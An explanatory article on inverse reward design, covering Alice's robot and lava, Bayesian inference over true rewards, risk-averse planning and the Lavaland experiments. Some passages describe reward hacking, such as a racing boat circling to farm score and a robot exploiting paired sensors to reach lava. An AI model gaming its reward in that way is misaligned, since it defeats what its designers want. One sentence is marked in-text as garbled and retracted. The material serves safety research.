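# Inverse reward design's assumption that the designer anticipated only the training environments

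## What inverse reward design assumes about the designer

Inverse reward design is a way of building robots that can cope with a badly written goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced it at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The robot treats the goal its designer wrote down as evidence of what she wants rather than as definitive, and interprets it in light of the situations she was designing for. The designer may be a person, a team or a program, and "robot" covers any artificial agent that plans with the goal it receives.

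Inverse reward design assumes that the designer tuned the robot's goal to work in certain known situations, and that her choice of goal gives no reliable information about any others. This assumption lets the robot identify which parts of its goal are unreliable, but if the assumption is false, the robot picks the wrong parts.

### Alice's robot

The 2017 paper illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects Rob to meet lawns and dirt paths on the way, and wants it to arrive quickly and keep off the grass where it can.

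To plan a route, Rob needs a description of its environment: the states it can be in (such as its cell on a grid map), the actions it can take (such as moving north, south, east or west), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the number of time steps available. This description doesn't include a goal, so Rob also needs a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Rob then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward.

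Alice picks features, which are properties that Rob can count along a path, such as steps, grass cells and lava cells, and gives each feature a weight. She doesn't assign a number to each cell of a map because those numbers would be useless on the next map. The reward of a path is the weighted sum of its feature counts, $r(\xi; w) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the path, $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature counts and $w$ is the list of weights.

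Suppose Alice sets the weights at −1 for every step and a further −2 for every grass cell. A route over the lawn takes six steps, four of them on grass, and scores −6 − 8 = −14. The dirt path takes ten steps and scores −10, so Rob takes the dirt path. If the dirt path were sixteen steps long, Rob would cut across the lawn. Both routes end at the target, so its weight doesn't affect the comparison. Alice watches Rob on a few similar maps, finds that it trades distance against grass about as she would, and stops testing.

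Rob then encounters lava. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell explained the lava by supposing that the company sends the robot to all fifty American states, including Hawaii. Alice never thought about lava, so its weight is zero. A six-step route with four cells of lava scores −6, which is higher than the dirt path's −10, so Rob drives into the lava.

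The weights Alice wrote down are the proxy reward. The true reward captures what she wants everywhere, and it would include a heavy penalty for lava, perhaps −50 a cell. Rob never sees the true reward, and Alice might be unable to write it out in full. On lawns and dirt paths, the same routes score highest under both rewards. The best routes differ only in the deployment environment, where Rob has to act after Alice has finished writing the weights.

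A zero weight is one way the reward function can fail to account for lava. In the paper's more realistic version, Rob has no lava feature at all. Alice has trained a perception system to recognise grass and dirt, and on lava it returns a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward. Either way, the reward Rob assigns to lava has nothing to do with Alice's wishes. A better model of physics would not necessarily help. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested a variant in which the robot can cross lava unharmed, but people who touch it afterwards burn their hands. Rob could predict all of that correctly and still not know how much Alice minds.

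### The reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the fact that Alice chose her weights while looking at maps without lava. On those maps, Rob takes the same routes whether lava has a penalty of 50, a weight of zero or a bonus of 50, so her choice of zero is no evidence of which she would endorse. Her weight on grass is more informative, because with a weight of zero Rob would have driven over the lawn in front of her, scoring −6 against −10 for avoiding it, and she would presumably have changed the weight. If the proxy reward were instead read literally, as the true reward in every environment, Rob's drive into the lava would be correct.

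A robot that reasons like this ends up fairly sure about the reward for grass and very unsure about the reward for lava. It uses Bayes' rule to compute its posterior, which is its probabilities over the possible true rewards given the proxy. It can then use risk-averse planning, judging each route by how it fares under the bad possibilities in the posterior, and go around the lava.

People interpret one another in much the same way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer as the speaker and her reward weights as the words. The listener must infer what she could have been trying to achieve with those weights, given the training environments she had in mind.

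Hadfield-Menell says in the interview that a robot should use the proxy even if it does not trust it, because a written reward is still a dense source of information about what its author wants. Hadfield-Menell (2021) also points out, in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that with this method the designer needs to specify correct incentives for only one decision problem, whereas a designer whose robot reads the reward literally must get them right for every situation the robot will ever meet.

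### Coverage and care

Under the paper's Assumption 1, the better a reward function makes the robot behave in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to have written it. The training environment is whatever environment or set of environments the robot believes the proxy reward was tuned for. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to rewards written separately for several environments and keeps the idea that the context in which the designer specified a reward determines what the robot may infer from it.

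Not every model of proxy rewards gives the environment this role. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the agent's environment. In inverse reward design, Alice's proxy is likewise independent of Hawaii, which she did not foresee, but it depends on a second environment, the one she worked in. Without this dependence, Rob would have no reason to trust the weight on grass more than the weight on lava.

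Assumption 1 combines two claims about Alice, either of which can be false while the other is true. The first is that the situations she considered are the ones that make up the training environment. The second is that she tuned the reward well enough to produce good behaviour in those situations.

Alice may have considered more than the training environments, or less. Perhaps she did think about lava, and left its weight at zero on purpose because Rob has heatproof wheels and nobody ever touches it. A robot that assumes a lava-free training environment will ignore her judgement and take ten steps where six would do. Or perhaps the test park has a pond in one corner, the proxy sends Rob straight through it, and Alice never looked at that route. A robot that counts the pond as part of the training environment will conclude that she is happy for it to drive through ponds. In both cases, she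 may have been careful about the terrain she did consider. She would have been careless if she had considered only dirt and grass, as the robot assumes, but quit after a single test run with the grass weight at half of what it should have been.

The model has a parameter for Alice's care but none for coverage. At $\beta = 0$, the carefulness parameter's lowest setting, the robot assumes that Alice picked her proxy at random, so the proxy carries no information. As $\beta$ grows, the robot assumes that she came closer to the best choice available. A user who doubts her care can lower $\beta$. But the calculation treats the training environment as a fact, so a user who suspects that Alice had something else in mind cannot account for that in the model.

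A single number is a crude way to model even the designer's care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their single, relatively simple model of designer error implicitly assumes, among other things, that errors are independent. This model does not fit a designer who underrates damage to lawns in every reward she writes. They left such systematic bias, along with studies of human designers, to future work.

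The experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" cannot show whether designers behave as Assumption 1 requires. They use a grid world called Lavaland, with a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps on which lava covers 5% of the cells. Coverage holds because the experimenters built it in. They also took the designer's place, drawing the proxy at random in the simpler versions and fixing it at +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass in the harder ones. Nobody had to tune a reward, so the experiments show only what a robot can do if Alice is as the model describes her.

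The method also assumes that the robot knows the training environment and that the designer correctly predicted how the robot would respond to each reward she might write. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states that the robot must know in advance the proxy, the set of proxies the designer chose from, and the behaviour each one produces. The true reward must also lie within the family of rewards that the robot considers. If Rob registered terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants, so Rob could not infer the true reward.

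### Which environment is the training environment?

So far the training environment has been a map on Alice's screen, but the 2017 paper describes it in two other ways. In the story it is the set of situations in which Alice tested Rob, while in the formal definition it is the environment in which the designer believes the robot will be deployed. When Filan pressed him on this point in the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell, who calls it the "development environment", gave it two meanings.

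In the first sense, the training environment is the one in which the designer actually evaluated the system. Hadfield-Menell describes a company that makes robots for tidying living rooms and builds a giant warehouse to represent, as far as it can, the range of homes its customers live in. It hires roboticists and loosely describes what it wants, and they adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in the warehouse. The company can log the floor plans, the objects in each room, the simulator settings and the roboticists' runs, and give the log to the robot. Filan compares this to a programmer knowing which dataset she trained on. Hadfield-Menell agrees that the robot's makers have access to the environment in this sense by definition.

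Anyone using the method should take the pond in Alice's park as a warning against reading too much into such a log.

*(Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.)*

Such a log has limits, as the pond in Alice's park shows. It records what the warehouse contained, including any staircase that no roboticist watched the robot approach. To learn which situations the roboticists considered, the company must also record which runs they inspected.

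On the second meaning, the development environment is the one the designer pictured, including where she expected the system to be and how she expected it to respond there to a given reward. Hadfield-Menell compares this to following instructions at work, where an employee who does not know what context the boss has in mind will misjudge what the instructions imply. The robot has no record of what the designer pictured, so it must estimate it. Asking her helps only in part, because people seldom think to mention what they take for granted. The two meanings can also lead to different readings of the same reward. If Alice tested Rob in a park without lava but had Hawaii in mind all along, her zero for lava is an oversight on the first meaning and a deliberate choice on the second.

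Hadfield-Menell also admitted that the model leaves out some important and "potentially large pieces of information". Designers tend to choose development environments that communicate what they think matters about the objective. A company that pays to build a nursery into its warehouse has revealed something about its priorities before anyone writes a reward, but inverse reward design does not use this information.

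His practical advice was that a designer who notices that the development environment lacks something found in the deployment environment should add it and design the reward with it in mind. This is sound for gaps the designer notices, but it would not have helped Alice, who never thought of lava.

Someone who wants to use the method on a real robot therefore has five jobs:

1. Fix the training environment. Record where the designer tested the reward and which runs she inspected, and ask what else she expected the robot to meet.
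2. Infer the posterior over true rewards from the proxy, the training environment and a value of $\beta$.
3. Plan in the deployment environment with that posterior, and take care where the plausible rewards disagree.
4. Check the designer. Compare the situations she considered with the training environment that the robot used, and look for signs that she tuned the reward in haste.
5. Repair what the check turns up, by correcting the training environment, changing $\beta$ or going back to the designer, and then run the inference again.

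## Working out what a written reward does and does not say

Rob has Alice's weights and needs to work out what she wanted when she wrote them. Rob starts with a model of how likely a designer with given wishes is to write each possible set of weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that Alice had particular wishes, given the weights she wrote.

### How the designer chooses a proxy

Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde{w}$ the proxy weights and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The true and proxy rewards are both weighted sums of feature counts, so a path $\xi$ is worth $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$ to Alice.

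Alice has to predict what Rob will do with the weights she gives it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write her prediction as $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})$, the probability that Rob takes path $\xi$. They make it proportional to $\exp(\tilde{w}^{\top}\phi(\xi))$, so Rob usually takes the best path and occasionally a worse one. Suppose the six-step lawn route and the ten-step dirt path were the only options. With weights of −1 per step and −2 per grass cell, Rob would take the dirt path with probability $e^{-10}/(e^{-10}+e^{-14})$, or about 98%. Averaging the two routes' feature counts, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected feature counts $\tilde{\phi}$, here 9.93 steps and 0.07 grass cells.

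Assumption 1 then becomes a formula:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

The product $w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is the true reward Alice can expect in the training environment from a robot that follows her proxy. Each extra unit of this reward makes her $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to write that proxy. With a carefulness parameter of $\beta = 0.5$, a proxy that earns four units more than another is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely.

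*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential as the maximum-entropy description of someone whose choices fall, on average, a fixed distance short of the best available reward. This description adds no further assumptions about which mistakes she makes. The larger the shortfall, the lower the $\beta$. The paper applies the same formula to demonstrations, physical corrections and switching a robot off, by treating each as a choice from a set of options and mapping each option to the robot behaviour it leads to. For a proxy reward, the options are all the proxies that the designer might have written, and the behaviour is whatever each would produce in training.

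### From the proxy back to the true reward

Rob considers many candidates $w$ for the true weights. Its posterior is

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}_v)\,dv$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior, Rob's probability for $w$ before it sees the proxy. The normalising constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$ runs over every proxy $v$ that Alice could have written, and $\tilde{\phi}_v$ is the list of feature counts that $v$ would produce. Dividing by it turns the exponential into a proper probability of writing $\tilde{w}$, given that Alice wants $w$.

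Suppose Alice could have written four proxies, each with a step weight of −1, a grass weight of 0 or −2, and a lava weight of 0 or −50. Rob considers the same four candidates for the true reward and gives each a prior probability of 1/4. The training map has the two routes above and no lava. To keep the arithmetic short, let Rob always take the best route, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* also assumes, and let $\beta$ be 0.5.

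Alice writes "grass −2, lava 0", which sends Rob down the dirt path. If her true grass weight is −2, the dirt path is worth −10 to her and the lawn route −14. Two of the four proxies lead to each route, so the probability that she writes this one is $e^{-5}/(2e^{-5}+2e^{-7})$, or 0.44. If her true grass weight is 0, the lawn route is worth −6, and the probability falls to $e^{-5}/(2e^{-5}+2e^{-3})$, or 0.06. Bayes' rule gives:

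| Candidate true reward | Dirt path | Lawn route | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass −2, lava 0 | −10 | −14 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| grass −2, lava −50 | −10 | −14 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| grass 0, lava 0 | −10 | −6 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| grass 0, lava −50 | −10 | −6 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Rob is now 88% sure that Alice minds about grass, and exactly as unsure about lava as it was before.

The 88% depends on what else she could have written. If she had been choosing among grass weights of 0, −2, −3 and −4, three quarters of her options would have led to the dirt path. A designer choosing at random would then produce that path more often, so the same choice would leave Rob only 77% sure. Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on an implicit set of options is risky because the robot never observes the set and may get it wrong.

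Even if Alice is a perfect designer, her maps only narrow the grass weight to a range. Jeon and colleagues show that as $\beta$ grows without limit, her choice becomes a constraint that the behaviour she chose must be at least as good, under the true reward, as any available alternative. With steps fixed at −1 and a grass weight of $g$, the dirt path is at least as good as the lawn only if $-10 \ge -6 + 4g$, so $g$ is at most −1. On the map where the dirt path takes sixteen steps, Alice let Rob cut across the lawn, so $-6 + 4g \ge -16$ and $g$ is at least −2.5. Rob learns from the two maps that the penalty for a grass cell is between 1 and 2.5 times the penalty for a step. Alice's −2 lies in that range, but Rob has no more reason to believe −2 than −1.5.

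### Why the lava weight drops out

Written out feature by feature, the expected true reward is

$$w^{\top}\tilde{\phi} = w_{\text{steps}}\tilde{\phi}_{\text{steps}} + w_{\text{grass}}\tilde{\phi}_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{lava}}\tilde{\phi}_{\text{lava}}$$

No path in the training environment contains lava, so $\tilde{\phi}_{\text{lava}}$ is zero whichever proxy Rob runs on. The last term vanishes from the numerator of the posterior and from every term inside $\tilde{Z}(w)$. What remains is a likelihood $L(w_{\text{steps}}, w_{\text{grass}})$ that does not contain the lava weight. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior splits into two factors:

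$$\big[L(w_{\text{steps}}, w_{\text{grass}})\,P(w_{\text{steps}}, w_{\text{grass}})\big] \times P(w_{\text{lava}})$$

The second factor is the prior on lava, untouched.

If the two weights aren't independent in Rob's prior, Rob can learn about lava indirectly. Suppose it starts out believing that 80% of designers who mind about grass also mind about lava, compared with 20% of those who don't mind about grass. Before seeing the proxy, it puts the probability that Alice minds about lava at 50%. Once it is 88% sure that she minds about grass, the probability for lava rises to 73%. All of that increase comes from the assumed link between the two weights, which Rob would have to get from somewhere other than Alice's proxy.

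The derivation requires that no available path contains lava, not just that Rob's chosen route avoids it. If the shortest route on the training map had crossed lava, Rob would have taken it under a proxy with a lava weight of zero but not under one with a weight of −50, so Alice's choice between them would have been informative.

Rob may also learn nothing about the weight of a feature that is present in training. The target's weight adds the same amount to both of Alice's routes, and this amount cancels between the numerator and the normalising constant $\tilde{Z}(w)$. Jeon and colleagues similarly note that when a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot learns nothing about the goal from her answer. If Rob left out $\tilde{Z}(w)$, a candidate with +100 for the target would look far more probable than one with +10, merely because it makes every path score higher. Hadfield-Menell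 and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to the features of every path in training leaves the posterior unchanged.

### A weight written on purpose

The proxy weights $\tilde{w}$ appear in the posterior only through $\tilde{\phi}$, the feature counts they produce in training. Suppose Alice had written "grass −2, lava −50" instead of "grass −2, lava 0". On a map without lava, Rob would have taken the same dirt path, which gives the same $\tilde{\phi}$. Every number in the table would therefore be the same, and Rob would still give even odds that lava is harmless.

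A designer who writes −50 for lava has almost certainly thought about lava and dislikes it, whether or not her test map had any. But the designer model leaves this out, so Rob discards her −50 just as it would a zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this. They write that two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training should count as equally likely, "regardless of which one the designer actually specified". The rule stops Rob from treating an accidental zero as intended, but it also makes him disregard a deliberate −50. *Active Inverse Reward Design* even makes use of the rule. Since only behaviour matters, a designer can write simple rewards over features she understands while the robot infers a more complicated true reward over features she never handles.

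Another approach treats the written weights themselves as the evidence. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, compare several ways of merging two rewards for the same task. In one of them, each written weight is the true weight plus Gaussian noise. If Rob used their standard deviation of 1 and had no prior opinion, a single written lava weight of −50 would make him confident that the true value lies between about −52 and −48. This would preserve a penalty Alice chose deliberately, but if she wrote zero by accident, Rob would be just as confident that lava is nearly harmless.

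The Gaussian reading has a second weakness: it ignores what the rewards make a robot do. In one test in a small simulated kitchen, both input rewards led the robot to bake another cake, with cake weights of about 0.1 and 1. The Gaussian method averages these to 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a more than one in five chance that the cake weight is negative. The robot, which was planning in a way that kept its options open, failed to bake, while all the other methods succeeded. Reading the weights literally up to noise therefore can't generally replace reading the behaviour, though for a feature that never occurs in training, the written weight is all the designer has supplied.

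### Two sensors that agree until they don't

The same calculation covers some cases of reward hacking, in which a robot earns a high reward by breaking the link between what the reward measures and what the designer cares about. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the score. Instead of winning the race, the boat learned to circle the wrong way round, collecting an item that raised the score.

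In the Lavaland version, Rob has two sensors, and each reports whether a cell is grass, dirt or target. They always agree in training, but deployment adds lava, which the first sensor reports as target and the second as grass. Alice's proxy uses only the first sensor, so a robot that follows the proxy literally may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target.

Suppose Alice put +10 on "target" and −2 on "grass", both from sensor one. In training, the two sensors' target counts are equal on every path, so only the sum of their weights affects the reward. The true reward could put +10 on sensor one's target count, +10 on sensor two's, or +5 on each, and the totals would be the same. The same holds for grass. Rob therefore learns the sums, but its beliefs about how to divide them between the sensors come from the prior. The division matters on a lava cell, which is worth +10 if Alice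 meant sensor one, −2 if she meant sensor two, and +4 if she meant an equal mixture. A real target, on which both sensors agree, is worth +10 in every case, so a cautious robot goes there.

If a change to the weights adds the same amount to the reward of every training path, Rob cannot tell from the designer's proxy whether to make it. This rule covers lava, the target at the end of every route and the paired sensors. Changing the weight on lava adds zero to every path, and changing the weight on the target adds the same constant to each. Raising one sensor's weight and lowering its twin's by the same amount also adds zero.

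### Computing the posterior

On a map with two routes and four proxies, $\tilde{Z}(w)$ can be computed in one line of arithmetic. In general, it has a term for every proxy the designer could have written, and Rob has to solve a planning problem to get the feature counts in each term. Ten possible values for each of three weights make 1,000 planning problems. The harder Lavaland maps use fifty features, and ten values for each weight would make $10^{50}$.

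*Active Inverse Reward Design* reduces computation by planning once for each proxy, storing the resulting paths and reusing them for every candidate true reward. Even so, it cuts the number of rewards from a million to ten thousand in its one experiment with the exact calculation.

The proportionality sign hides a second normalising constant, which makes the posterior add up to one over all candidates. Computing it requires no further planning, and Rob can often avoid it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* uses the Metropolis algorithm, which moves between candidate weights and accepts or rejects each move based on the ratio of two posterior values. The second constant cancels because it is the same for both candidates, but $\tilde{Z}(w)$ differs from one candidate to the next, so it stays in the ratio and Rob has to approximate it. Statisticians call such a problem doubly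 intractable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One is to draw a limited number of proxies at random and add up their terms, together with a term for the candidate itself:

$$\hat{Z}(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_w) + \sum_{i} \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the list of feature counts from planning with the $i$-th sampled proxy, and $\phi_w$ is the list from planning with $w$. (The 2017 paper omits the exponential from the first term, an error that Hadfield-Menell's thesis corrects.) Rob computes each $\phi_i$ once, so each new candidate requires solving one planning problem.

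The extra term helped in practice, and the thesis offers a likely reason. The largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under $w$ than the behaviour that $w$ itself produces. A random sample can easily miss that behaviour. Suppose the true grass weight is −2 and Rob samples a single proxy, which happens to favour the lawn. The estimate of the constant is then $e^{-7}$, and the estimated probability that Alice writes a proxy favouring the dirt path is $e^{-5}/e^{-7}$, or 7.4, an impossible value above 1. With the candidate's own term included, the estimate is 0.88.

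The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^{\top}\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Rob plans in the training environment with the proxy, records the feature counts, and acts as if Alice had shown it $\beta$ demonstrations with those counts. $\beta$ is higher when Rob believes Alice is more careful.

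In the table's example, $\beta = 0.5$ counts as half a demonstration of the dirt path, and the shortcut gives the same 88% as the exact calculation. They match by coincidence, because the lawn route loses by four units under one grass weight and wins by four under the other. When three quarters of the available proxies lead to the dirt path, the exact figure drops to 77% but the shortcut still gives 88%, because the shortcut doesn't account for what else Alice could have written.

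### When no candidate is right

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the candidate rewards Rob started with, so Rob cannot learn a reward that was not among them. The colours on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' maps show that this can be a serious problem when Rob sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. Targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow on a screen is full red plus full green, so if the reward is only a weighted sum of the three colour values, a target cell must be worth exactly as much as a lava cell and a grass cell combined. No choice of weights can therefore reward the target while penalising both lava and grass.

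Any colour-based reward that matches the harder Lavaland proxy on the target (+1) and on grass (−0.2) must give red a weight of +1.2, so it rewards lava more than the target. Rob no longer has the uncertainty about lava that protected it when lava had its own feature. Because the target contains red, the training map now affects what Rob believes about lava, and it leads Rob to the wrong conclusion.

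A wider family of candidate rewards can help. A fourth feature for red and green occurring together would let a reward favour yellow cells and still penalise red ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* infers true rewards with hundreds of such interaction terms from proxies that have none. A wider family matters more if the robot will work somewhere new. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a robot that stays in the kitchen where it learned its reward can use any reward that produces the right behaviour there. If it moves to a new kitchen, the candidates have to include the true reward.

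## Planning cautiously where the reward says nothing

After the inference, Rob is fairly sure that Alice minds about grass and has learned nothing about lava. It still has to pick a route. The obvious rule is to take the route with the highest expected reward, averaged over the posterior, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this rule ignores the uncertainty that the inference worked to preserve. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its feature counts, so

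$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right] = \mathbb{E}[w]^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

and Rob plans exactly as if the average candidate were the true reward.

Training left the lava weight at its prior, so the prior alone determines whether the average candidate sends Rob across lava. Suppose Rob gives equal probability to lava weights of −50, 0 and +50. The average is zero, the same as Alice's accidental zero, so the six-step lava route scores −6 and beats the dirt path, which scores −10. The table in the previous section had only 0 and −50 as candidates. Their average is −25, so the lava route would score −106 and Rob would go around. But that caution would come from the choice to leave +50 off the list, which nothing Alice did supports.

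Hadfield-Menell says in the AXRP interview that maximising expected reward would in practice differ little from following the literal proxy. He allows that averaging over possible rewards makes some difference if the proxy the designer wrote is not the most probable true reward.

### Planning for the worst candidate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a finite sample of candidates $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and choose the route whose worst score in the sample is highest:

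$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

If the sample contains lava weights of −50, 0 and +50, the lava route's worst score is −6 − 200 = −206. The dirt path scores −10 under all three weights, so Rob takes it.

A second version looks for the worst candidate separately at every step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

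where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. This is more conservative. Suppose a six-step route crosses one cell of lava and one of ash, and the way around takes twenty steps. One candidate puts −10 on lava and 0 on ash, and the other does the reverse. Under either candidate the short route scores −16, which beats −20, so the first version takes it. The second version charges for both cells, gets −26, and goes around, even though neither candidate penalises both terrains.

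When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods before their main experiment, the per-step version was substantially more robust, even though the reward it plans against may match no candidate. The choice of planning method mattered more than any other they varied. They suspect the per-step version did better because the sample was small. If three unfamiliar terrains are each harmful in one candidate out of ten, independently, then in a sample of twenty candidates there is a 68% chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one candidate, which is all the per-step version needs. The chance that some single candidate penalises all three is 2%.

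Taking the minimum at each state is also easier to compute, because it gives each state a fixed reward and Rob can then use an ordinary planner. The route-wide minimum doesn't split into rewards for single states, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming.

### What to compare a route with

Hadfield-Menell recalls in the AXRP interview that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that the reason took him a long time to find. The cause was constants that the inference cannot detect because they add the same amount to every route. These constants drift at random while the sampling algorithm looks for probable candidates, so each candidate ends up with a different one. Filan objected that the constants should cancel when Rob compares the average scores of two routes. Hadfield-Menell conceded that they might, but they do not cancel when Rob compares worst-case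 scores.

The target's weight can act as such a constant. Suppose Rob's sample contains two candidates. In the first, lava is harmless and the target is worth 5. In the second, each lava cell subtracts 50 and the target is worth 300. The lava route scores −1 under the first candidate and 94 under the second, while the dirt path scores −5 and 290. The worst score is −1 for the lava route and −5 for the dirt path, so Rob drives into the lava despite planning for the worst case. The candidate that penalises lava also gives the target a high weight, so it doesn't produce the worst score for either route.

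The cure is to choose a reference point to which every candidate must assign the same value, and to score each route relative to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- **The initial state.** Its features are set to zero, so staying put scores zero under every candidate.
- **The training feature counts.** Rob subtracts the reward that each candidate gives to $\tilde{\phi}$, the feature counts that the proxy produced in training.
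- **All available routes.** Rob subtracts $\log \int \exp(w^{\top}\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, which is large when a candidate offers a lot of reward. What remains is the log-probability that a nearly optimal robot with that reward would take the route.

In the example, let the proxy's route in training be ten steps of dirt to the target, and let Rob also have the option of staying where it is:

| Plan | Lava harmless, target +5 | Lava −50, target +300 | Worst score, initial state | Worst score, training counts | Worst score, all routes |
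|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | −290 | −290 |
| Lava route | −1 | 94 | −1 | −196 | −196 |
| Dirt path | −5 | 290 | −5 | 0 | −5.3 |

The original scores already give zero for staying put, so the first reference point leaves them unchanged. Rob no longer drives into the lava, but only because it stays put. With the other two reference points, it takes the dirt path. This path has the same features as the route from training, so it scores zero relative to the training counts under every candidate reward.

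The training counts also did best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison. They attribute this to the deployment maps resembling the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route much like those from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

Hadfield-Menell argues more generally in the interview that the reference point determines the robot's fallback behaviour and cannot be inferred. If a robot is to act differently when it doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case." He sees this as where its makers build in the predictable part of its behaviour.

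When Rob uses the training counts, it relies a second time on its beliefs about the training environment. If optimizing the proxy took Rob through a pond that Alice never noticed, $\tilde{\phi}$ includes the pond cells, and Rob would treat driving through a similar amount of pond as its safe default.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method, inference and cautious planning together, in Lavaland. They generated maps on which neighbouring cells tend to have the same terrain. The test maps contained 5% lava and otherwise kept the training map's proportions of dirt and grass. They ran four conditions:

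1. **Side effects.** The robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava never occurs in training.
2. **Reward hacking.** The robot has the paired sensors from the previous section, which disagree only on lava.
3. **Raw observations.** The robot has no terrain features. Each cell gives it 50 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the terrain. The proxy comes from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
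4. **Classifier features.** A classifier trained on the same three terrains labels each cell, and the proxy puts its weights on the labels.

In the last two conditions, the designer cannot write a penalty for lava because nothing she built detects it. The robot can still infer that many weightings of the 50 numbers would have produced the same behaviour in training, and that some of them give lava cells a very low reward.

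The experiments compared how often a robot touched lava when it took the proxy literally and when it used either of the two approximate posteriors. Inference with cautious planning reduced the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The pattern was much the same with raw observations as with terrain features. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. A test map has many lava cells, and the literal robot goes wrong if the classifier labels even one of them as a target. The robots that use inference also struggle, because they plan on terrain labelled by the classifier and have to work out their uncertainty about the raw observations from those distorted labels.

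The share of runs that touch lava is a lenient measure of success because it leaves out how long the robot took and whether it reached its destination. A robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. The experimenters had also chosen their planning method using the feature encodings from the first two conditions, so the results for those conditions are somewhat inflated.

A larger limitation, noted earlier, is that the experimenters built the assumption about the designer into the set-up. Rob was therefore right in every run about what "Alice" had overlooked. It was also right that the overlooked terrain was bad, since lava was the only new terrain on any map.

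### Does ignorance justify avoidance?

Alice did not consider lava, so Rob has reason to ignore the zero she assigned it. But lava might still be as harmless as gravel. To justify avoiding it, he must also assume that unfamiliar things are more often disastrous than wonderful, or that the disasters are larger than the benefits.

The numbers from Alice's map show how much of this premise is necessary. Suppose each lava cell subtracts 50 from the reward with probability $p$, adds 50 with probability $q$, and otherwise makes no difference. The route with four lava cells then has an expected reward of $-6 - 200p + 200q$, against −10 for the dirt path. Rob does better on average by taking the dirt path only if $p - q$ is greater than 0.02. If lava is as likely to add 50 as to subtract it, Rob should take the shortcut and save four steps. If lava can never add reward, Rob should avoid it whenever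 the chance of losing 50 per cell is above 2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids lava but also avoids potentially good things it has not seen before, "like a giant pot of gold". They expected asking the designer to matter more than caution in the long run. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell adds that the unknown terrain could be a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to its goal, which is just as plausible as lava from the robot's standpoint.

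Hadfield-Menell defended risk aversion as a substitute for a better prior. He said that the 2017 experiments used a Gaussian prior out of laziness, and that a realistic prior would have heavier tails, giving extreme rewards more probability. Filan replied that heavy tails make no difference if they are symmetric, because extreme gains then balance extreme losses. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the low tail should be heavy. He added that this means adjusting the mathematics to get the desired behaviour, and that changing the planner's objective directly might be easier.

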